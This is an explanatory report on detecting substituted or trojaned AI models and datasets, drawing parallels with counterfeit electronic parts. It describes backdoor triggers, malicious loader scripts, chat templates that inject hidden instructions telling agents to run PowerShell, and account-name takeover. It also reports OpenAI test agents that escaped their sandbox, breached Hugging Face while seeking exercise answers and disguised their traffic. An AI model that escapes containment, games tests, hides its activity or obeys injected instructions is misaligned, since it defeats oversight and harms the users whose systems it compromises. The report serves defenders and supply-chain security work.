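# Detecting Substituted or Trojaned Model Checkpoints and Datasets in AI Pipelines

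## Counterfeit parts and their equivalents among AI models and datasets

Organisations that build AI systems often download a model that someone else trained, adapt it and combine it with datasets from other sources. Before using the model, they have to check whether it is the one named on its label and whether it contains hidden behaviour. A substituted model is a different model from the one named, such as a cheaper or older one. A trojaned model may be correctly labelled, but it contains a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted and that appears only in the presence of a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a pattern in an image.

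The electronics industry has faced a similar problem for decades. Makers of aircraft, missiles and medical devices buy chips through long chains of distributors, and some of the chips are fakes. The industry has responded with rules on sources, laboratory tests and shared reporting systems. Much of that experience is relevant to AI. A major difference is that most counterfeit parts are inferior goods sold for profit and tend to show physical defects, while attackers build trojaned models to perform normally under test.

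### What passes through an AI pipeline

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A checkpoint is the set of files that stores them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task, and produces a new checkpoint called a fine-tune. An adapter has a similar effect but takes far less storage. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves the base model's files unchanged and supplies small corrections that software adds to the weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA adapter might store two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, and their product has the same shape as the original table. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and merging combines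 the weights of two or more models into one model. A dataset is a collection of examples used to train or test a model.

Most of this material is shared on model hubs, sites where anyone can publish and download it. The largest, Hugging Face (2026), reports that it reached 13 million users in 2025 and hosted more than two million public models and half a million public datasets that year. By August 2026, the totals had reached 2.96 million public model repositories and one million datasets, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research.

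In a typical pipeline, a company publishes a base model, and a volunteer quantizes it to fit on a single graphics card. A second volunteer fine-tunes the quantized model on medical conversations from several public datasets. A hospital supplier then downloads the result, adds its own adapter and ships a product, though nobody at the supplier saw the base model being trained. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped such lines of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations.

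A model's ancestry matters because a flaw in the weights can pass from parent to child. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) usefully counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then undergoes more training, quantization or merging, but not if it only borrows the architecture or code. The family trees, however, depend on publishers to name the parent in a tag on the child's page. A publisher who omits the tag or names a more respectable parent changes the recorded ancestry without changing the weights.

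### What counts as counterfeit

For years the US Defense Department had no common definition of a counterfeit part. *Defense Supplier Base* (2010), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that one of the department's supply centres called a part counterfeit only if it misrepresented a trademark, while another also counted false claims about quality and performance. The department's databases of deficient parts had no code for counterfeits. An Air Force official searched the written descriptions in one of them and found that 3 of more than 94,000 entries discussed counterfeits.

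The Department of Defense defined "counterfeit materiel" (equipment and supplies) in 2013, and GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) reproduces the definition. It means "an unauthorized copy or substitute" that has been identified, marked or altered by someone other than the item's "legally authorized source" and has been misrepresented as an authorized item of that source. An item counts as "suspect counterfeit" as soon as its appearance, a test result or any other evidence suggests that it could be a counterfeit in this sense. The department's *DoD Counterfeit Prevention Policy* (2024) has replaced the 2013 text and refers readers to an online glossary for its terms.

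A standard contract clause, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), defines the same ideas specifically for electronic parts. It expressly includes used parts that a seller represents as new, and false statements of grade, serial number, lot number, date code or performance. Its threshold for suspicion seems slightly higher, requiring "credible evidence" that provides "reasonable doubt" about authenticity. Under either wording, a buyer can act on a suspicion before anyone has proved it. That would suit AI, where proof may take even longer because an investigator can suspect a backdoor for months without finding its trigger.

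The main definition is harder to apply to models. A volunteer who compresses a published model and labels the result honestly has misrepresented nothing, so the ordinary derivative on a hub is not counterfeit. Someone who alters a laboratory's weights and uploads them as the laboratory's own release has clearly made a counterfeit. But suppose an attacker plants poisoned data (examples designed to give a model a behaviour the attacker wants) in text on the web, and a reputable laboratory trains on that text and publishes the model in good faith. The model has a backdoor, but it comes from its legally authorized source under its true name, so it falls outside the 2013 definition. It also falls outside the contract clause, which requires that someone "knowingly" mismarked or misrepresented the part. Proof of who published a model therefore doesn't assure a buyer that it has no backdoor.

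### The Senate inquiry

The investigation that the US Senate Armed Services Committee opened in March 2011 is the clearest illustration of how a fake gets past several competent buyers in a row. Committee staff asked a number of large defence contractors, and some of their testing companies, to identify cases of suspected counterfeits that they had found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases, according to *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012), the transcript of a November 2011 hearing. *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components*, from the aviation news service AIN, gives the years as 2009 and 2010 and the number of individual parts as more than one million. It adds that over the same period the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), the US database for sharing reports of nonconforming and suspect counterfeit parts,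 received only 271 reports of suspect counterfeits.

Staff then selected about 100 cases and traced the parts back from buyer to seller. More than 70 percent of the trails led to China, and nearly all the others led to known resale points in Canada and Britain for parts from China. The cases came from what the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, called "just a slice of the defense contracting universe", so the percentage is better evidence of where the trade centred than of how large it was.

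One of the trails began with chips in the ice detection system of the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft. BAE Systems, which made the system, had bought about 300 of them from Tandex Test Labs in California, which it had hired to find the parts and screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex bought them from a company in Florida, which had bought them from an affiliate of a company in Shenzhen. Tandex screened the first 50 and sent on the remaining 250 or so without inspecting them. The chips turned out to be used parts.

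In another case, a Chinese supplier got counterfeit memory chips past testing by first sending a distributor 18 samples, which tested as authentic. The supplier then sold another 10,000 chips for use by the contractor L-3 Communications, whose rules at the time allowed it to accept them without more tests. Levin also described "sprinkling", in which a counterfeiter cuts up a reel of good parts and splices the pieces into the beginning, middle and end of several reels of fakes, because companies often take their samples from those places.

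This trick is harder to play with a checkpoint than with a reel, because the whole file can be checked with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Two downloads with the same hash are the same model. Datasets are more exposed because they are long lists of separate items. If an attacker alters 250 examples in a million, a reviewer who reads a thousand at random has only about a 22 percent chance of seeing any of them. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers could repeat the L-3 supplier's trick almost exactly, by answering the customer's trial questions with the real model and later questions with a cheaper one.

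### Seven kinds of counterfeit

*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) sorts counterfeit chips into seven types. Some have close equivalents among models and datasets, and others have almost none.

| Type | In electronics | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used part sold as new | None for wear; a false history is possible |
| Re-marked | A part with a false name, grade or date | A renamed model, or a smaller or compressed one sold as the full one |
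| Overproduced | Extra units that a contract factory sells on the side | A leaked or unlicensed copy |
| Out of specification | A reject that reaches the market | A failed or unfinished training run issued as a release |
| Cloned | An unauthorized copy of a design | Stolen weights, or an imitation under the original's name |
| Forged paperwork | False or misapplied certificates | A false model card, licence or dataset description |
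| Tampered | A part altered to fail or leak secrets | A trojaned checkpoint or poisoned dataset |

Re-marking is the counterfeiting method that transfers most directly to AI models and datasets. *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* (Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2013) describes how counterfeiters remove a chip's printed marking with abrasives or chemicals, coat the surface to hide the scratches and print a new marking, often to pass off a commercial chip as a more expensive military one. Buyers can trust these markings too much. When GAO investigators working undercover for the Senate committee ordered parts using part numbers that committee staff had invented, suppliers filled the orders. Renaming a model is easier than re-marking a chip because the model's name is a line of text.

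Size and numerical precision in models correspond to grade in parts. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. A buyer who downloads the compressed version under the full model's name might notice the smaller file, but a seller could hide the difference by converting the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit format. This wouldn't restore the lost precision, so each small block of weights that shares a scale would still contain at most 16 distinct values. Customers who use the model only over a network can't check the file's size or its weights.

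Recycling, by contrast, has only a partial equivalent among AI models. Earlier use ages a chip, and the heat and force of removing it from an old circuit board can damage it further, but model weights do not degrade with use or copying. A model can still be given a false history, as when someone presents a fine-tune of another company's model as a model trained from scratch. The buyer then takes on the original model's licence terms and any flaws in its weights without knowing that there is an original model to investigate.

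The AI equivalent of an overproduced chip is a leaked checkpoint, which raises a purely legal problem. Guin and his co-authors warn that chips made outside a contract may have skipped the maker's usual tests, so they can be worse than genuine ones. A leaked checkpoint is bit for bit the same as the original, so its hash matches, and no examination of the file can show that the person offering it had no right to do so. Electronics laboratories face a milder form of this difficulty. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) proposes a way to recognise fake memory chips by their measured properties, but acknowledges that it might miss overproduced chips and chips with forged papers, because the same company usually designed and made them.

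Factory rejects and cloned chips both have equivalents among AI models, though the incentives differ. Selling a reject recovers some of the money spent making it. Giving away a failed training run on a free hub recovers none, so a bad checkpoint under a release name is more likely to be an uploading mistake than a fraud. Cloning a chip saves the cost of designing one, and the counterfeiter either takes the chip apart to learn its design or steals the design files. Similarly, a counterfeiter can clone a model by collecting its answers and training an imitation on them, or by stealing its weights. If the weights are already public, the counterfeiter only has to copy them to an account whose name resembles the real publisher's to produce a spoofed artifact, and can then change the copy in any way.

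The two industries differ most, in ordinary conditions, in their paperwork. A chip may come with a certificate of conformance, and a forger can invent one or attach a genuine certificate to the wrong lot. The equivalent document for a model is the model card, a page describing its origin, abilities and limits, which anyone can copy in a minute. In the collection that Laufer and colleagues studied, 67 percent of models had a card. A derivative model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derivative models had cards containing phrases that mark automatic generation. The stated licence changed in 15 percent of some 320,000 recorded steps from parent to child, most often to a less restrictive one and sometimes against the parent's terms. Carelessness probably explains most of this. A sparse card or a doubtful licence is therefore weak evidence of fraud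 on a hub, whereas a false certificate on a shipment of military chips would be enough reason to stop it.

Tampered parts are the rarest of the seven types of counterfeit described in the electronics literature, but the most important for AI. Guin and colleagues distinguish a "silicon time bomb", a chip that behaves differently under certain conditions, from a backdoor, through which a chip sends secret information to an adversary. What AI researchers call a backdoor is much closer to the time bomb. An attacker can tamper with a chip's silicon or the software that runs on it, and likewise with a model's weights or the program code that sometimes accompanies them.

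### Defects on the surface and behaviour on cue

Recycled and re-marked parts account for more than 80 percent of counterfeit incidents in figures that Guin and colleagues cite, and the testing standards of the time mainly addressed those two types. They are also the types that leave traces, such as solder residue on a chip's legs or remnants of an old marking under the new one, which an inspector can find with a low-power microscope. When BAE examined its suspect chips from the P-8A, many had bent leads, and parts that should have been virtually identical differed in size. At L-3, the first warning came when the memory chip's failure rate rose from 8.5 to 27 percent.

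Many counterfeit parts work when first switched on. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "a counterfeit part may pass all production testing" and fail later because it was damaged during removal or was already near the end of its life. Counterfeiters also adapt to inspection methods. Thomas Sharpe, vice president of a parts distributor with its own test laboratory, described a new coating that resisted the acetone test then used to detect repainted chips. Similarly, a trojaned AI model can pass its tests, and attackers can adapt to detection methods.

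The weakness in a used chip is a by-product of heat, handling and age, and the seller gains nothing when the chip fails. More heat and use tend to expose the weakness, so electronics makers run burn-in tests, which stress chips for long enough that the weak ones fail early. A backdoor is deliberate and does not degrade with use, and the model can work as advertised on every input that lacks the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, and a team that tested a billion random ones would almost certainly miss the right one.

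## Fake and tampered models found on public hubs

Researchers found several groups of malicious models on Hugging Face in 2026. Most of the attackers used much simpler methods than a backdoor in the weights. They gave ordinary malware the name of a well-known model and waited for people to run it, and some of the fakes had no weights.

The download counts in these cases range from 108 to about 244,000, but they don't show how many victims there were. One server can download the same model many times, an attacker can download a model to make it look popular, and a person who downloads a malicious file may never run it.

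### Fakes with no model inside

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository (a model's page and files on the hub) called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the publisher copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run one of its files.

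That file, loader.py, first printed fake training output to look like a normal model loader. It then called a function with "verify checksum integrity" in its name, which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attacker could replace it without changing the repository. On Windows, the command led through two further downloads to a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently.

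The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer gives no estimate of how many people ran the file. It also found six repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier, under names based on Qwen, DeepSeek and other model families. Their loader fetched its commands from the same address. Hugging Face removed the imitation after HiddenLayer reported it.

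A campaign that began in September targeted servers with graphics cards. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported for the Russian news site SecurityLab that Pluto Security had traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. Most were disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. The attacker relied on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets Python code supplied with a model run while the model loads. Some legitimate models need this setting because standard software does not yet support their design. On servers where it was enabled, the attacker's code ran before any weights loaded.

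The most popular of the 31, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it if anyone stopped it. The script also deleted rival miners, and some versions gave the attacker a remote command line. Hugging Face's automatic scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, missed all of this. According to Antipov, the scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect the harmful behaviour of the Python code.

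Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope then removed the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. By 28 October, qwen2-tiny alone had 28,412 downloads. Pluto's researchers warned that the download count was not the number of infected servers, and more direct evidence suggests a smaller operation. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

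A similar fake had appeared in March. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 model that was a 10.2-kilobyte file that opened a remote command line for the attacker. It had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads. Each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet run. The file's size was good reason for suspicion, since even a model with only ten million weights takes up about 20 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

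On 24 November, JFrog researchers uncovered a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, named after Meta's Llama models. They concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent was part of ARTEX, a system for offensive hacking, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that loading the model with trust_remote_code switched on caused it to collect the passwords and access keys stored on the server and save them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that blocked traffic to unknown websites would probably still have let this upload through.

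Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the fake model on its own machine, which published the agent's own OpenAI key and database password. It then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how software loaded them. About five hours after the first fake, it uploaded a second, named after the French company Mistral's models. The first fake had stored some of its code in pickle files, which hub scanners check because they can run commands when opened. The second had no weights and no pickle files, and Hugging Face did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no stolen data from anyone except the agent itself. The person who directed the agent has not been identified.

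### Working models with something added

Five malicious models on Hugging Face kept working as models, unlike a fake with no weights, which fails as soon as someone tries to use it. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports finding them through the security project Malspark by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 226,310 of these repositories held files in GGUF, a format that people commonly use to run models on their own computers.

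A GGUF file usually contains the model's weights and a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Pillar Security demonstrated this attack in July 2025, and Düzgün's scan found attackers using it on the hub. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that he read 572,184 templates without running any of them.

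The larger of the two campaigns came from a new account called Mir2k. On 22 November, it created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon, such as "Qwen4-27B". The other two received working models on 22 and 24 November. Each model file had a Windows program of about 11 megabytes attached after the weights, in a part of the file that software running GGUF models does not read. The templates were still clean.

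On 26 November, the publisher replaced both templates. The new ones included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The first version searched only the user's Downloads folder. About nine hours later, the publisher replaced the templates again, and the new line searched the user's whole profile. The program could record keystrokes, watch through the webcam, steal browser passwords and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

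The supplier that deceived L-3 had also sent good samples first. A reviewer who chatted with one of the Mir2k models on 25 November would have seen nothing odd, because the program was present but inert. A company that kept using the exact file it had approved would have avoided the trigger, while one that automatically fetched the latest version would have received it a day later without another review.

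The second campaign, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents with three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. Whenever the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction that told an agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. This was in effect a triggered backdoor, though the hidden behaviour came from readable text rather than from the weights. Most testers would type "What is" within minutes, but the model could not have carried out the instruction unless they had given it the same tools as a real agent.

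The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, 1,946 of them for Mir2k's two models and 482 for timdedid's three. Düzgün's title presents these downloads as victims, although his text acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out the discrepancy and adds that nobody knows how many computers were infected. The number may be far lower than the download count, because copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November lacked the trigger, and later ones did harm only if someone ran the line on Windows. Faisal reports that the download count had risen to 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled the repositories.

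Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. File size may be part of the reason. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and the more popular of Mir2k's two models has nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. On 29 November, KIberblick found that one of the timdedid files, though removed from one hub, was still available on Ollama, a separate service for running and sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the file by its hash without having to download it.

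All five models were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for models whose safety training someone has removed. According to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such tags in July. The label makes good bait because the original developer rarely offers such a version, so anyone who wants one has to get it from somebody else, often a stranger, and expects the weights to differ from the official release.

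### The breach of Hugging Face

Even a model from the right account could be dangerous if an intruder altered it on the hub. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* recounts one way to do this, which HiddenLayer had earlier demonstrated. An attacker could imitate the automated account that converts models to a safer file format, and so submit changes to other people's repositories and replace their models.

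In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had been testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traces the attack to a malicious dataset. The company's servers automatically process datasets that users upload, and this one's settings caused a server to reveal its own passwords and later to run the attackers' code. The agents had escaped from their test environment, and Hugging Face believes that they were looking for the answers to the exercises. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a model that it used only for internal research.

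Anyone who had downloaded a model that month needed to know whether the agents had changed it. Hugging Face's first notice reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and described the company's own software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) as "verified clean". The packages and images matched their expected hashes, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the Italian technology company noze's summary of the later findings. A match is direct evidence that the files were unchanged, provided that the intruder could not also alter the list of expected hashes. "No evidence of tampering" is a weaker claim because it depends on how complete the records are and how well the investigators could read them.

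The full report, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Investigators had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days, partly from logs on an outside server that the agents had taken over. The summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, is firmer than the first notice. It states that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected to the hacking exercises, and that no other public models or datasets were affected.

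Some of the evidence behind Hugging Face's assurances is good, but it has limits. The agents obtained permission to change some of the company's source code, and a review found no unauthorised changes. But the agents had disguised their traffic so well that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reconstructing the agents' encryption key. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls the company's assurances "bounded findings" because they cover only the machines and logs that the company examined. noze noted at the time that no independent investigator had confirmed the account.

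The agents' aim is perhaps more reassuring than the logs, because they wanted test answers and had nothing to gain from altering anyone's model. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the hack report, said the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The same reassurance would not apply to an intruder who had come to plant a backdoor. A customer who recorded a model's hash before the attack began on 9 July can check for tampering directly. If the hub still serves a file with the same hash, the intruders did not change it.

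### Backdoors in the weights

The attackers described above relied on malicious code and false names, and none of their models is a confirmed case of a backdoor in the weights. The nearest thing to one was the text in timdedid's template. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes an older group of models, named nullifAI by the security company ReversingLabs, that also relied on malicious code, using pickle files to open a remote command line. Some models that scanners flag may not be attacks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* traces many of the flagged models to a South Korean research network and suggests that security researchers may have made at least one.

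Backdoors in model weights are probably rare among ordinary criminals. Malicious code can steal a password within seconds of someone running it, while a backdoor in the weights helps an attacker only if someone uses the model where its hidden behaviour is useful to the attacker. Planting a backdoor also takes more skill than copying a model card, and an attacker who only wants to mine cryptocurrency doesn't need one.

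The lack of confirmed cases is much weaker evidence about a patient attacker, such as a spy or saboteur, because the methods that exposed these fakes would not have exposed a backdoor in the weights. HiddenLayer and JFrog examined program code, Pluto had the attacker's misplaced backups, and Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and for extra data after the weights. His tool can rebuild an infected file without the malware, but it copies the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain. The hub's scanners missed even a readable Python script in a repository with 28,412 downloads.

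Asking users would not help much either, because the owner of a trojaned model might not have noticed anything wrong. Senate staff learned of far more suspected counterfeits by asking defence contractors directly than GIDEP had on record, but those contractors already had failed tests or suspicious-looking parts to report.

The timdedid attack depended on an agent that could run commands, and anyone who opened the template could read the malicious instruction. Training the same behaviour into the weights would leave no such text to find. As more companies let models run commands on their computers, ordinary thieves may have more reason to learn how to train such behaviour into a model.

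## Choosing a source: authorized distributors and model publishers

Buyers of electronic parts try to avoid counterfeits mainly by choosing a trustworthy seller, and rely on laboratory tests when they can't find one. The safest seller after the maker is an authorized distributor, which has a contract with the maker to stock and sell its parts. The distributor's parts normally come straight from the maker, so a counterfeiter has few chances to add fakes. An independent distributor has no such contract and may buy from other traders, factories with surplus stock or people who salvage parts from old circuit boards.

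The Defense Logistics Agency supplies about 90 percent of the US military's repair parts. According to GAO, the agency follows industry standards that treat buying from makers and authorized suppliers as the most effective way to avoid counterfeits. Under those standards, a buyer who has to use an independent distributor should consider extra measures such as testing. GAO cites no experiment comparing careful buying with testing, but there are good reasons to put the source first. Laboratories often test only a sample, and a dishonest seller can make sure the sample is good, as L-3's supplier did. A good source also protects the buyer against fakes that no test can yet detect.

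SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks sources by risk in its standard AS5553, which the Defense Department adopted in 2009. Makers and their authorized suppliers are at the low end, while independent distributors and brokers, who typically look for a part only after a customer asks for it, are at the high end.

GAO's analysis of GIDEP reports from fiscal years 2011 to 2015 fits this ranking. Of the 319 different suppliers identified in 296 reports, 88 percent were independent distributors, 10 percent were mid-level manufacturers (which build subsystems), and about 2 percent were other kinds of suppliers.

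These percentages don't show how much riskier an independent distributor is, because GAO did not adjust for the number of parts each kind of supplier sold. Almost half of the 526 reports named no supplier, and a named supplier might have unknowingly bought the fakes from someone else. GIDEP's staff also classified the suppliers from their own knowledge of the industry, and GAO could not verify the classifications. Even so, the split is so lopsided that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

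### The order of preference in US defence contracts

The Defense Department has turned this principle into a contract clause, *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023). Its number is 252.246-7008 in DFARS, the department's supplement to the federal acquisition rules. The clause sets out three steps:

1. The contractor must first go to the original maker, the maker's authorized suppliers or suppliers that get the part exclusively from them. This step covers parts that are still in production and parts that one of these sources has in stock.
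2. If a part is out of production and none of those sources has it, the contractor may buy from a supplier that it has approved itself. It must use established industry standards to choose the supplier, take responsibility for the parts' authenticity and let the government review its choice. It can buy without waiting for that review unless the department objects.
3. If neither group can supply the part, the contractor may go elsewhere, but it must promptly notify the government in writing, inspect and test the part, and provide the test records on request. The same duties apply if a subcontractor refuses to accept the clause, or if the contractor cannot confirm that a part is new.

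A contractor that is neither the maker nor an authorized supplier must also be able to trace each part from the original maker to delivery. If it can't, it must inspect and test the part. It must include the same terms in its subcontracts, except those with original makers. Parts from government stock are not exempt, but the government must replace any that turn out to be counterfeit.

The overhaul of federal acquisition rules that began in 2025 has so far left the order of preference unchanged. DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) replaced the surrounding regulation from 1 February 2026 but kept the order and the clause's number. The replacement is interim. Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors' Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul* reports that the department asked contractors that month to suggest changes before formal rulemaking,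 so the text may change again.

### Why buyers leave the authorized channel

Many buyers of electronic parts use independent distributors because they have no better option. Weapon systems often stay in service long after chipmakers have stopped producing the parts inside them, and authorized distributors eventually run out. Shortages also lead buyers to independent distributors. But on a plain reading, the second step of the defence clause covers only parts that are out of production, so a year-long wait for a part still in production would not justify using that step.

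People turn to unofficial publishers for versions of a model that the maker doesn't offer, such as "uncensored" models, or quantized versions and GGUF files when the maker publishes only the full-size weights. Some makers also restrict who may download the original, so people look for a copy elsewhere. Shortages aren't a reason, because anyone can copy a model file.

Even when a maker publishes a compressed version of its model, users can confuse it with someone else's. In *fix*, the developer fl0rianr (2026) describes such a problem in a program that downloads models from Hugging Face. LiquidAI and a separate account, unsloth, had each published a compressed version of the same LiquidAI model. The program dropped the account name from both, so they had the same name on the user's computer.

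A company that needs a smaller model can download the official weights and quantize them itself with free software, while buyers of obsolete chips usually have no comparable option. This takes some skill and computing power, but it removes one of the most common reasons for trusting a stranger's file. An uncensored model or a specialised fine-tune is harder to reproduce, since the publisher may not have released the training data or explained the method.

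### What counts as an authorized source for a model

Downloading a model from the maker's own website or its account on a hub is the closest equivalent to buying from the maker. The difficulty is knowing which account that is. Hugging Face puts a verified badge on some organisations' pages. According to its *Advanced Security*, the badge comes with a membership setting for organisations that have a paid plan and have verified a domain name, such as a company's web address. The badge is evidence of who runs the account, but it does not mean that anyone has checked the models.

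Genuine publishers may also lack a badge. In *Request Organization Verification for "Qwen" (Official Alibaba Tongyi Lab LLM Series)*, a user called myazid asked Hugging Face to verify the account that publishes Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggests that one of the hub's best-known publishers had no badge at the time. A buyer who rejected every account without a badge would reject some official releases.

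An account's name is even weaker evidence. In May 2025, a member of the Debian project, which produces a free operating system, noticed that a "debian" organisation already existed on Hugging Face. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, concluded that it had no link to the project's domain, debian.org, because his Debian email address did not let him join. He set up a temporary organisation called DebianOrg, which was the project's real account until Hugging Face transferred the "debian" name to the project, as Kastner later reported.

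Following a link to the hub from the maker's own website is safer than searching the hub by model name, because an impostor can choose almost any name that isn't already taken. In May, Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced a "Base only" filter that hides fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions. This should make original models easier to find, but if the filter relies on publishers' own tags, an untagged fake could still appear among the originals.

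Some makers also publish through official mirrors, which are copies on other sites that the maker runs or endorses. Other copies come from volunteers. Anyone can duplicate a public model on Hugging Face with one command, but the duplicate loses the original's version history, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. A buyer can't see from the duplicate's history when each file changed or who changed it, though the files may still be identical to the maker's.

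Cloud companies offer catalogues of models that customers can run on rented servers. For some models, the cloud company is an authorized distributor under an agreement with the maker, but for others the catalogue fetches files from a public hub. In Google's catalogue, Vertex AI Model Garden, a green check mark beside a Hugging Face model meant Google had verified that the model could run on its service. Customers could easily mistake the mark for a check on who had published the model.

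### How an attacker can take over an old account name

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, showed how this confusion could let an attacker into a customer's cloud servers. Software usually requests a Hugging Face model by the account name followed by the model name. When an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name.

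The researchers illustrate the attack with an imaginary company, DentalAI, that publishes a model called toothfAIry. Hospitals and developers write "DentalAI/toothfAIry" into their software. DentalAI later deletes its account, and requests for the model fail until an attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model called toothfAIry. The software then starts working again, but it now downloads the attacker's model.

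A second version of the attack causes no failed downloads that could warn users. Suppose another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes DentalAI's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so nobody has to update their software. But if an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the same requests go to the attacker.

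Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on real services. They found models in Google's catalogue whose original accounts no longer existed, registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a remote command line. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of a command line in the environment running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim, and several such models on Kaggle, Google's data science site.

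*Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* describes how Legit Security researchers used archived Hugging Face pages in 2023 to find renamed accounts. They took over "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face already knew of this weakness and told them it had a mechanism to protect popular names, but it blocked this one only after they reported it.

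After receiving Unit 42's report in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models whose original accounts have disappeared. It stops customers from deploying those models. This reduces the risk, but an attacker who registers a deleted account's name between scans might still succeed. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano reported no equivalent fix from Microsoft or Hugging Face and wrote that the risk remained. Neither company appears to have announced a general fix since.

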